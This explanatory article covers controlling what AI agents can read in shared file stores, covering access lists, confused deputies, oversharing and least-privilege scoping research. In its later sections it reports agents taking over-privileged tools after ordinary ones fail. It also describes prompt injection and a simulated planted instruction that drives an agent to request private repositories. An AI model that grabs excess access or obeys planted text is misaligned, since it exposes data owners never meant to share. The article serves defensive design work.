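# Giving an AI Agent Access to Part of an Organisation's Files

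## How shared files, access rights and agents fit together

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to search, read and write files. Companies connect agents to their shared files so that staff can ask for a summary of a contract, or a draft of next month's plan, without hunting for the documents. But few companies let all their staff read all their files. Payroll, board papers and medical records are restricted to a few people, and the person asking the agent may not be one of them. Giving an agent access to part of an organisation's files therefore means deciding which files it may use, on whose behalf, and who may see what it writes. Most of the methods for controlling this access are decades older than language models and were designed for people and ordinary programs.

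### Who may open a file

A shared file store is a service, such as Google Drive or Microsoft's SharePoint, that keeps an organisation's documents in one place and controls what each person may do with them. A person's access rights to a file determine whether they can see that it exists, read it, change it or share it. The store usually keeps these rights in an access-control list attached to the file. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines an access-control list as a list of the principals that may have access to an object. A principal is anything that can hold rights, such as a person, a group or a program.

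Together, the access-control lists for all the objects in a system form a grid. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes this grid as an access matrix, with one row for each party that can act and one column for each object. Each cell holds the actions that the party may perform on the object. Most cells are empty, so real systems do not store the whole grid. They split it up, commonly by storing each column with its object as that object's access-control list.

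An invented firm has four people and ten files. Ana is the finance director, Ben an engineer, Chloe the HR manager and Dev an outside contractor. The matrix below, transposed so that the files are rows, shows who may read each file.

| No. | File | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handbook | reads | reads | reads | reads |
| 2 | Project plan | reads | reads | reads | reads |
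| 3 | Technical specification | reads | reads | – | reads |
| 4 | Client contract | reads | reads | – | – |
| 5 | Budget | reads | – | reads | – |
| 6 | Salary table | reads | – | reads | – |
| 7 | Board minutes | reads | – | – | – |
| 8 | Redundancy plan | reads | – | reads | – |
| 9 | Code notes | – | reads | – | reads |
| 10 | Sick-leave record | – | – | reads | – |
| | **Files each person reads** | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

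Each row is one file's access-control list, and each column shows everything one person can access. The store only has to check one list to determine who may read the salary table, but it has to check all ten to determine what Ben may read. An agent searching on Ben's behalf needs the list of files Ben may read every time it searches.

Access rights in this firm do not simply widen with seniority. Ana can read the most files but cannot open the code notes or the sick-leave record. Giving the agent the same access as the most senior person would therefore shut out some material that colleagues need and expose a great deal that they should not see. Ben's and Dev's access differs by one file, the client contract.

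### Groups, folders and links

A table like this one shows access rights at a single moment. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that people who learn about access control from the matrix tend to forget the rules for changing its cells, and that two systems with identical matrices can behave very differently because those rules differ. In an ordinary office, the cells change mostly through groups, folders and links, often without anyone looking at the file's own access list.

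According to Google's developer guide, each permission in Google Drive pairs a role, such as reader or writer, with a type of holder: a single user, a group, everyone in the organisation's domain, or anyone. If Ben and Dev belong to an "Engineering" group, the access list for the code notes needs one entry instead of two, and a new engineer gets access by joining the group. Drive lists people whom an owner has removed from a limited folder under "Access removed", but according to Google's help page, they can still open the item through a group that has access or through a general-access setting. If an owner removes only Dev, Dev can therefore still open the notes through the Engineering group.

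According to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*, anyone with access to a Drive folder has at least the same access to everything inside it. The one exception is a subfolder that an owner has marked as limited, which people cannot open if their only access comes from the parent folder. Owners could previously also withhold a single file from some of a folder's readers. Google ended this from 22 September 2025 (*Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions*, 2025) and set February 2026 as the date for enforcing the change on all programs that use Drive's interface (Google, 2025). The old arrangement let two colleagues see different contents in the same folder, which made it hard to work out who had access to what. An owner who wants to protect one file now has to put it in its own subfolder and limit that subfolder. Microsoft's SharePoint, by contrast, lets the owner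 of a document library stop it from inheriting permissions and set separate ones.

Suppose the firm keeps its salary table in a limited subfolder of a project folder that all four people share. If someone tidying up drags the table into the project folder, Ben and Dev can read it, even though nobody has added them to any access list. A smaller leak remains even when everyone is careful, because a limited subfolder normally still appears, greyed out, to people who can open the folder above it. If it were called "Redundancy plan", Ben could learn quite a lot from the name alone. A program working with Ben's rights can also fetch the subfolder's details, but not its contents, through Drive's interface.

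Links are the loosest of the three. Microsoft describes a sharing link in its 365 services as a revocable secret key. An "Anyone" link works for whoever holds it, without signing in. A "People in your organization" link works for any member who has it, but not for guests. A "Specific people" link works only for the people the sender has named. The first two kinds make a file searchable through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, only for people who have opened the link. But when someone sends an organisation-wide link by Outlook email or Teams chat, the system activates it automatically for up to a hundred individual recipients. If Ana emails such a link for the budget to Ben by mistake, Ben's assistant can find the budget even if Ben never opens the link.

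The main practical difference an agent makes to an existing file store is probably that it searches everything within reach on every request, whereas a person with too much access has to come across a file by chance. A forgotten link or a misplaced file therefore starts to matter once somebody asks a question that it answers.

### One request, from question to saved memory

Ben asks the agent when the second delivery is due and what the client will pay for it. The date is in the project plan and the price is in the client contract. Ben is allowed to read both.

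The agent works in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, describes how the model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until it has finished. Here the first action is a search. The model turns Ben's question into a query, perhaps "second delivery date payment", and the search tool returns the passages that match best. This step is called retrieval. The passages then go into the context, which is the text the model reads when it produces an answer. The context also contains Ben's question and the agent's standing instructions. If the model decides that it has the date but not the price, it may search again before writing its reply.

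According to Microsoft's account of the Copilot architecture, Copilot takes the user's prompt and gathers related material through Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to mail, chats and documents. It gathers only what the signed-in user has permission to see. It then sends the prompt and this material to the language model and returns the response. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, chats, meetings and projects among the sources, so the material extends well beyond files. After responding, Copilot stores the prompt and the response in the user's chat history.

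In a design like this, the system checks access after it receives the query and before it returns the results. Once a passage from the contract has entered the context, it is plain text without the contract's list of permitted readers. What happens to it next depends on how the rest of the system treats text.

Lahjouji and Colaco argue that chatbot designers could enforce privacy by filtering the final answer, but that agents have no such single point of control. They count six places where information can get out: the search queries, the material retrieved, whatever the agent sends to a tool, its messages to other agents, its saved memory, and the answer. If the contract is in dollars and the agent sends the price to an outside currency converter, the price has left the firm before Ben reads the answer, and a filter on the answer would not catch the leak. The user would struggle to notice,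 because an agent typically retrieves more than it returns and nobody inspects the steps in between.

Finally, information from the contract can end up in the agent's memory. Besides the chat history, many agents keep notes for later sessions, and this one might save the line "client pays on second delivery" along with the amount. If the agent also uses these notes to answer Dev, who isn't allowed to read the contract, it could reveal the amount when Dev asks about the delivery schedule. The contract's access-control list wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would answer from its notes without opening the contract.

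### Least privilege and ambient authority

The standard advice for limiting such damage is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Answering Ben's question required two files. Ben's own rights cover five, and an account with access to the whole store would cover ten. Even an agent limited to Ben's rights can therefore reach three more files than the rule allows, and if something goes wrong, those three are exposed for no benefit.

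File stores make the rule hard to follow because their access-control lists, in practice, name user accounts, which administrators can keep track of more easily than every program that starts and stops. Miller and colleagues identified this problem long before anyone built such agents, and knew of no list-based system that treated each running program as a separate holder of rights. A list has no natural way to name "the agent, while it looks up a delivery date for Ben", so a program that Ben starts ordinarily gets all of Ben's access rights.

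The program also uses this authority without selecting it, which Miller and colleagues call ambient authority. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up. On an ordinary computer, a program asks for a file by name, and the request succeeds or fails according to whose account the program runs under. The program never specifies which right it is relying on, or for what purpose. This is harmless while the program works for one person, but becomes a problem when it holds rights from two parties.

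### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

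A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write to SYSX. It could, so the debugging output replaced the bills.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reason to use them. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX either, because someone with proper rights to that directory might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed and require changing the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. It is called a "confused deputy" because it acted for others without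 distinguishing whose rights it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of its name, so a customer without a ticket for BILL could not direct the compiler to it. A sharing link is roughly similar, since it both identifies the file and opens it. Miller and colleagues also favour capabilities, but warn that a careless program that tries each capability it holds until one works can still be tricked in the same way.

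Drive and SharePoint rely mainly on lists, so the compiler's problem carries over to agents almost unchanged. Suppose the firm's agent has an account that can read all ten files, and all four people can use the agent. Dev cannot open the salary table, but he can ask the agent what Ben earns. The agent's account is on the list, so the store returns the file. Hardy remarks that the compiler's code had been correct until someone added the licence. Similarly, the agent may work exactly as its makers intended, and connecting it to the file store introduces the fault.

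An agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect, since the compiler took instructions only from the person who ran it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not distinguish between instructions and data. An agent may therefore treat a sentence in a file as an instruction. Planting such sentences to exploit this is known as prompt injection.

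### Where information crosses a boundary

Whether information reaches someone who should not have it depends on what the agent reads, who sees its answer, and what is kept afterwards.

In the salary question, the agent reads too much. This can happen because the agent's account can open more files than the user can, or because of oversharing, where files are open to more people than their owners intended. Microsoft says Copilot reads only what the user may read, which addresses the first cause but not oversharing. If someone accidentally saved the salary table in the project folder, Ben has permission to read it, and the assistant can quote it to him without breaking any access rule.

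An agent can also reveal information to the wrong people when it was allowed to read the files. In a chat channel that all four share, Ana asks the agent why next year's budget looks so tight. The agent uses Ana's rights to open the budget and the redundancy plan, both of which she may read, and posts an accurate reply where Ben and Dev can see it. The system checked only Ana's rights, and only when the agent retrieved the files. A stricter design would apply the intersection rule, under which the agent may use only material that everyone in the audience may read. In this channel, that would be the handbook and the project plan, so Ana would not get a useful answer there.

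Derived data, such as summaries, memories, search indexes and models trained on the files, stays behind. When Chloe asks for a summary of the sick-leave record, the agent saves it as a new document in the project folder. The document takes its permissions from that folder, so the summary has four readers although the record has only one. Search indexes carry a similar but less visible risk. Many store each passage as an embedding, a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the text from those numbers. Derived data can also remain accessible to someone who has been removed from the original's access list. When Dev's contract ends, the firm can take Dev off all four lists in an afternoon, but if the agent saved a summary of the technical specification to a folder Dev can still open, Dev can read it until someone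 finds it.

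## Deciding which files the agent may read

Before an organisation decides what an agent should read, it needs to know what its staff can already read, because an agent that works with a person's access rights can also read any files shared with that person unnecessarily. The invented firm can check this by reading ten access-control lists, but a company with thousands of shared sites needs a separate project to do it, and many companies skip the check. Even correct permissions cover everything a person may need over years of work, so the organisation then has to limit the agent's access to what one task needs.

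### How files end up open to too many people

Oversharing usually starts as a convenience. Someone opens a product launch site to the whole company so that nobody has to ask for access, and two years later a colleague saves a draft contract there. Someone sends a link that works for all staff because naming twelve recipients takes longer. An engineer moves to sales but stays in the engineering group. Microsoft also lists broken inheritance as a risk. A file or folder with broken inheritance no longer takes its permissions from the site above it, so it stays as open as it was when an owner tightens the site's permissions.

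If these permissions contain mistakes, an assistant that obeys them can show employees files they should not see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a sketch that the technology adviser Kyler Cheatham posted on 1 December 2026. An employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. It finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security start-up Zenity, told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells monitoring for corporate agents and Bargury gave no numbers, so his remark is evidence that such leaks happen but not of how often.

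According to Bargury, permission systems relied on the effort of searching to deter curious people, but agents don't get tired. Brenda did not even have to suspect that the file existed.

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey by Syskit, which sells governance software for Microsoft 365. Syskit questioned 327 IT and security decision-makers at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. About three-quarters of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing first. The survey also found that 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff, 33% had files shared with "Everyone", and only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access.

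Syskit sells a remedy for the problems it reports, so its headline figures deserve some suspicion. It says 90% of organisations had a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years, but only 39% had confirmed one, and the rest merely suspected it. The gap between what organisations believed and what they could show is harder to dismiss. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer.

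### Microsoft's clean-up procedure

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot and publishes a procedure with three phases: an optional pilot, deployment and continuing operation. *Episode 1*, its guide for customers with an E3 licence, allows two to four days for the pilot. The administrator exports a list of the hundred most visited SharePoint sites, assesses them, and switches Copilot on for a few users with access to low-risk content. *Episode 2*, for customers with the higher E5 licence, adds automated permission reports and data assessments.

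The most visited sites are a sensible place to start, but that list will rarely include forgotten sites, which an agent can still find. For those, administrators need the permission reports, which show public links, broken inheritance and oversized groups. The reports count each person once, even if they belong to several groups, so they show how many people can open a site. The administrator can then ask each site's owner to review the access. According to EPC Group, a consultancy, administrators can request up to 1,000 of these reviews a month from the site permissions report and have to write scripts for any more.

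Microsoft offers three controls that can limit the exposure in the meantime. Restricted Access Control limits a site to a chosen set of users, even if its existing permissions allow others, and is the only one of the three that changes who can open a file. Restricted Content Discovery keeps a site out of Copilot and company-wide search without changing its permissions. Restricted SharePoint Search, which Microsoft describes as temporary, limits Copilot's search to sites the organisation has listed.

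Practitioners disagree about how far to rely on hiding files. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot Deployment* (2026) recommends first assigning a few licences, because only real user activity can test the other steps, and then preparing Restricted Content Discovery. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls every measure other than correct permissions a stopgap or a refinement, and advises never using Restricted SharePoint Search.

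Syskit, which again has a commercial interest, is right that hiding files has limits. Suppose Chloe accidentally saves the redundancy plan on a site open to all staff. If an administrator hides the site from search, Ben's assistant stops finding the plan, but Ben can still open it by browsing to the site. EPC Group also reports that the change can take over a week to reach Copilot on sites with more than 500,000 items. Software faults can defeat such controls too, as one did with Copilot's handling of confidential emails in early 2026. The lasting fix is to remove the all-staff entry from the site's access list.

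### Two files instead of eight

Suppose the firm has done all this, and every access list is correct. Ana asks the agent to draft the monthly project status report. She can still read eight files, and so can an agent with her rights. The report must cover which milestones the team has reached and what remains to be built. The milestones are in the project plan (file 2), and the remaining work is in the technical specification (file 3).

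For this task, the agent therefore needs permission only to read files 2 and 3 and to create one new document. It doesn't need to change or share either file, and its access can end when Ana has her draft. It gets no access to six other files that Ana can read: the handbook, client contract, budget, salary table, board minutes and redundancy plan. Nobody would mind the agent reading the handbook, but a status report that mentioned the redundancy plan would do serious harm. If the agent can't open the plan, a bad search result or a misjudgement by the model can't cause it to reveal the plan in the report.

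Ana's own rights exclude two of the ten files, or 20%, and the task's grant excludes eight, or 80%. The percentage alone is a poor measure of the grant's quality, because an empty grant would exclude 100% and produce no report. If the client also wants to see spending against budget, the agent lacks file 5 and has to stop or leave a gap. This is a false denial, meaning that the system refuses access the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that designers should judge least-privilege mechanisms by their false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they prevent.

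The firm could arrive at a grant in four ways:

| Method | Who decides | Effort | How it grants too much | How it grants too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed folder | Whoever sets up the agent | Once, then keeping the folder tidy | The folder holds other files, or gains them later | A needed file is elsewhere |
| Files picked one by one | The person asking | Some for every task | The person adds files just in case | The person forgets a file or doesn't know of it |
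| Approval on request | The person asking, whenever the agent needs more | Grows with the number of requests | The person approves without reading | The person refuses or doesn't answer |
| Computed from the task | A program, within limits that someone has set | Large at first, then small | The program predicts too broadly | The program predicts too narrowly |

A fixed folder suits a task that recurs in the same form. If the firm keeps the plan, the specification and the client contract in one folder, an agent with access to that folder can read one more file than it needs for the status report, which may be tolerable. The risk grows as colleagues add files, because the agent can read each new one without anyone deciding that it should.

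Picking files by hand gives the agent exactly the right ones here, because Ana knows which two documents matter. It works less well when she wants the agent's help because she doesn't know where the information is.

### Approval on request

With approval on request, the agent starts with access to few or no files and asks when it needs one. This deals with needs that nobody foresaw, such as the client's question about the budget. But the requests interrupt people, who after enough of them start to approve without reading, a habit called approval fatigue.

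According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts. Most requests from a working agent are presumably reasonable, so this doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to study the next one closely. Anthropic then built a mode in which model-based classifiers decide whether to approve actions. In a test on 52 overeager agent actions, the classifiers missed 17%, or about nine.

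*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether people approve the wrong things. Its 205 participants trained an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data that the assistant would share with a tool, they could always allow it, allow it just this once, refuse it just this once, or always refuse it. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data that the task did not need, and participants were warned that this could happen.

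No participant got every decision right, and fewer than one in five got at least 90% right. When participants mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they shared it about 78% of the time. They also made the opposite error, withholding passport information in 54% of requests although it is often essential to the task. Over-sharing was more common, though participants were more careful with highly sensitive data such as social security numbers.

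Wu and colleagues also built a program that predicts these decisions, so that users would face fewer prompts. It gives a language model the user's earlier choices and recommendations based on people who chose similarly. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that the user would have refused, and refused 14.8% of those that the user would have granted. When it decided only the requests it was most confident about, about a quarter of the total, and left the rest to the user, its accuracy rose to 94.4%. Without a history of the user's choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, and choices on one to four earlier queries added 10.8 percentage points.

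The main objection to this approach is that it predicts what people would agree to share rather than what the agent needs. People tend to over-share, so a program that predicted their choices perfectly would over-share too. The study also concerned people's own data, whereas in an office Ana would be approving access to a salary table about her colleagues. Her willingness to share it is a poor guide to whether the agent should have it.

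### Predicting permissions from the task description

A program can instead try to work out what the task requires before the agent starts. Noyan argues for this in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, reasoning that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons or evades monitoring. The follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), tests the idea on 600 written requests to an invented company with six departments. Each request is labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

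Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. It must be within the limit for the user's department, a classifier must predict from the wording of the request that the task needs it, and no rule may forbid combining it with the other permissions. One such rule stops most departments from combining database access with web requests, which could send the data outside the organisation. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model, on 500 requests and tested it on another 100.

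Noyan measures how much exposure the system removes by giving each of the fifteen permissions a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, for a total of 31. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of this weight on average, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The pattern resembles the firm's 20% and 80%, because a department's rights, like Ana's, cover far more than one task. The rules against combinations added nothing measurable while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

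The 84.4% includes permissions that the system removed by mistake, so the error rates matter as much as the score. At its standard setting, the small classifier granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks. It withheld a necessary one in 21%, and in those cases the task would fail or the agent would have to ask for more access. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11%. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real deployment should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No version met both conditions.

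The permissions are also too coarse for shared files. Three of them, for reading databases, emails and wiki pages, accounted for 58% of the unnecessary grants at the setting Noyan recommends. Permission to read a database covers both harmless and sensitive records, so even a better classifier couldn't grant access to only the harmless ones. Noyan proposes splitting such permissions by the sensitivity of the data. An equivalent system for the firm would need a permission for each file, or at least separate permissions for project files and personnel files.

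An attacker who can insert text into the task description can also make the classifier grant too much access. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), limits this risk by predicting a ceiling on access for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available, so text the agent reads later can't influence the prediction.

### Computing permissions from the agent's plan

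*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out which permissions to grant an agent from the agent's list of planned tool calls. It relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one application to act in another without sharing a password. OAuth groups permissions into scopes, each of which allows certain operations, such as listing or deleting messages. MiniScope uses the services' public documentation to determine which operations each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does, MiniScope treats the first as broader.

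It then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. The cost of a scope $v$ is the number of operations it allows, and $x_v$ is 1 if the system selects it and 0 if not. The problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v$$

while making sure that at least one selected scope covers each planned call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best answer. Suppose a plan needs to search and to read. One scope allows three operations, including search, and another allows four different ones, including read. A third allows five, including both. The narrowest scope for each call gives the agent seven operations in total, whereas the third scope alone gives it five. Such overlaps are common, and in Google Calendar 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route.

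If the plan needs scopes that the user has not yet granted, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow each scope once, for the session or always, or refuse it. A separate program holds the user's credentials and checks every call, so the agent can't submit a harmless plan and then take broader actions.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on invented requests to ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. It added 1–6% to the running time. When asked to choose the smallest permissions themselves, commercial language models succeeded in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The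 extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the interface advertised only reading.

MiniScope reduces approval fatigue but does not remove it. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Asking about every operation required four times as many confirmations from a simulated security-conscious user as MiniScope did.

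MiniScope's larger limitation for a file store is that it restricts operations, not files. For the status report, it could stop the agent from deleting or sharing anything, but a scope that allows reading Ana's files would cover the salary table as well as the project plan. Zhu and colleagues say the system could be extended to specific resources by inspecting the details of each planned call. They chose not to make this the default because asking users about each resource could overwhelm them and lead them to approve everything.

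There may also be no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether its optimum is unique. Suppose Ben asks for the status report, and the list of unfinished features appears in both the technical specification and the code notes. The agent could use files 2 and 3 or files 2 and 9. Either pair is sufficient, and neither contains the other. Both pairs have the same number of files, so someone has to decide whether file 3 or file 9 is more sensitive.

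A grant can match a plan exactly and still be excessive if the plan was a poor choice. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, compare drafting a report locally from approved records with sending the same records to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs permission to disclose the records, but the task does not, since the first plan completes it without that permission. They conclude that least privilege should apply to the plan rather than to the individual call.

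### Getting agents to choose less

How far an organisation can narrow an agent's access therefore depends partly on whether agents prefer plans that need less of it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 scenarios, each offering an agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of cases. The rates ranged from below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

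Models used powerful tools much more often when ordinary tools failed. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error on the first call, and many models then switched to a more powerful one. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce the use of powerful tools, and increased it for one of the two models tested. Training specifically aimed at using less privilege lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

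Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose making access cost something that the agent can see. Under their "elastic least privilege", the agent permanently holds a small baseline and can borrow more within an outer limit set by the owner. Each loan expires, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing, and uses up points from a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

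$$\frac{1}{1-\varphi}\sum_g h_g w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of each borrowed permission $g$ (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administering), and $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking. The fraction $\varphi$ measures how close the agent has come to a forbidden combination. One such combination is sensitive data, untrusted input, and a way to send information out or change something outside.

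In the firm, the baseline for the status report would be reading files 2 and 3. If the agent needs to check a payment date in the client contract, it borrows permission to read the contract. The contract is sensitive, so the agent now has one of the three forbidden ingredients, $\varphi$ is one third, and the loan uses 1.5 points a minute. If the agent also borrows permission to write to a page that outsiders can see, it has two ingredients, and the two loans together use 12 points a minute, ignoring the small increase for repeated requests. The system would then refuse any loan that added untrusted input, whatever the budget.

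When the budget can't cover a request, the system asks the owner to decide and adds any further requests to the same prompt. In one simulation, a coding agent is meant to summarise public issues, but a planted instruction leads it to request one private repository after another. The owner sees a single prompt for 22 repositories, which a person is much more likely to notice than the fifteenth routine prompt of the day. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to illustrate the design and have not tested it with a real agent. The design's guarantees also assume that the agent has no other route to the files, such as a credential stored inside a tool.

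Their central hypothesis is that agents shown the cost of access will use less of it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) first tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced these costs. The share of scenarios in which a model turned to a powerful tool too early fell most for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Notes in the same format about response times did not reduce this share for any model.

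On most models, however, the cost notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. A model would try each of the three ordinary tools once, get a temporary error each time, and then use a powerful one, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The notes helped more when the researchers also instructed the model to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level first. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely took too much access, but without the notes or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually reported the errors and stopped.

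The researchers conclude that visible costs complement enforcement but do not replace it. If the project plan fails to load while the agent is drafting Ana's report, a well-behaved agent will try again, but a less careful one may search everything it can reach. Under the two-file grant, that search can return only the plan and the specification.

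## Choosing whose access rights the agent uses

Before the file store opens the two files Ana's status report needs, it checks an account's access rights. That account may not belong to the person who asked for the files. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the model choosing an action, the user who requested it, the software holding the login and the service receiving the request can all be separate parties. Suppose Ben asks the agent about next year's budget in Slack, a workplace chat service. The model chooses to open the budget, the agent's platform attaches a login that Ana set up earlier, and the file store receives a request in Ana's name. The file store then opens the budget, although Ben isn't allowed to read it.

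Whose access rights the agent uses depends on how the firm connects it to the files. With delegated access, the agent works with the rights of the person who asks. With an agent account, it has its own rights. With a shared connection, one person, usually the agent's builder, links it to the file store, and everyone who uses the agent reaches the files through that link.

### How a person lends access rights to an agent

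Delegated access normally relies on OAuth, the standard MiniScope also uses. When Ben first connects the agent to Google Drive, the agent's platform sends his browser to Google's login page with a list of the scopes it is requesting. Ben logs in and agrees. Google returns a one-time code, and the platform exchanges it for an access token, a string that represents Ben's permission. The platform attaches this token to every later request. Drive identifies Ben from the token, checks that the scopes allow the operation, and then checks Ben's rights to the file.

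Both checks have to succeed. If $A_p$ is the set of files that person $p$ may open and $S$ is the set that the scopes cover, the agent can open

$$R_p = A_p \cap S$$

This set can't contain a file outside $A_p$, so the agent can't fetch anything for Ben that he couldn't open himself. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* requires this, allowing delegation to narrow a person's authority but never to widen it.

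As with MiniScope, though, a scope for reading files can cover everything the person may read, so $S$ often narrows the agent's access very little. Some agents skip the separate permission and work inside the user's own session. Kalyanasundaram, who works at the identity-software company WSO2, objects that nobody can then use a log to tell the agent's actions from the user's. For example, if Ben's agent opens the client contract, the log shows that Ben opened it.

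An agent can run a report scheduled for Monday at seven on a permission Ben gave months ago, because the platform usually stores a refresh token as well as an access token. Access tokens expire quickly, and the platform uses the refresh token to get new ones without Ben having to log in again. If the refresh token has expired, or the agent needs something Ben never approved, the run has to stop or wait for him.

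*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, recommends a method called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication for such cases. The agent's request goes to a device that Ben has registered, such as his phone, with a message explaining what the request is for. The agent can carry on with other parts of the task until he answers. This works well when one person is responsible for the task. If four people share a channel and the agent needs the budget, the firm still has to decide which of them should receive the request.

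OpenAI avoids the problem for shared ChatGPT tasks that start when something happens in a connected app. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, each colleague who receives such a task schedules their own copy, which uses that colleague's connections and permissions. If the firm's four staff all wanted a summary of new project files, they would have four tasks and possibly four different summaries, and Dev's would leave out the client contract.

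### An account of the agent's own

An administrator can give the agent its own account, perhaps called "status-agent", and add it to the access-control lists of the files the agent needs. The agent's software then obtains a token by proving its own identity, without any user taking part. OAuth has a separate procedure for this, the client-credentials grant. The file store checks only the agent's rights and records the agent's name. Scheduled work can run at any hour because nobody has to log in.

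Everyone who can use the agent can now reach the same set of files, $G$. Person $p$ gains the files in $G$ that are not in $A_p$, so the exposure depends on how carefully the administrator chose $G$. For the status report, $G$ contains the project plan and the technical specification. Ana, Ben and Dev may already read both, so the only gain is Chloe's access to the specification. If the administrator adds the client contract so that the agent can answer questions about payments, Chloe and Dev both gain access to it, making three gains in total. An account that can read all ten files produces 17 gains. As with Hardy's compiler, users can then get the program to use access rights that they don't have themselves.

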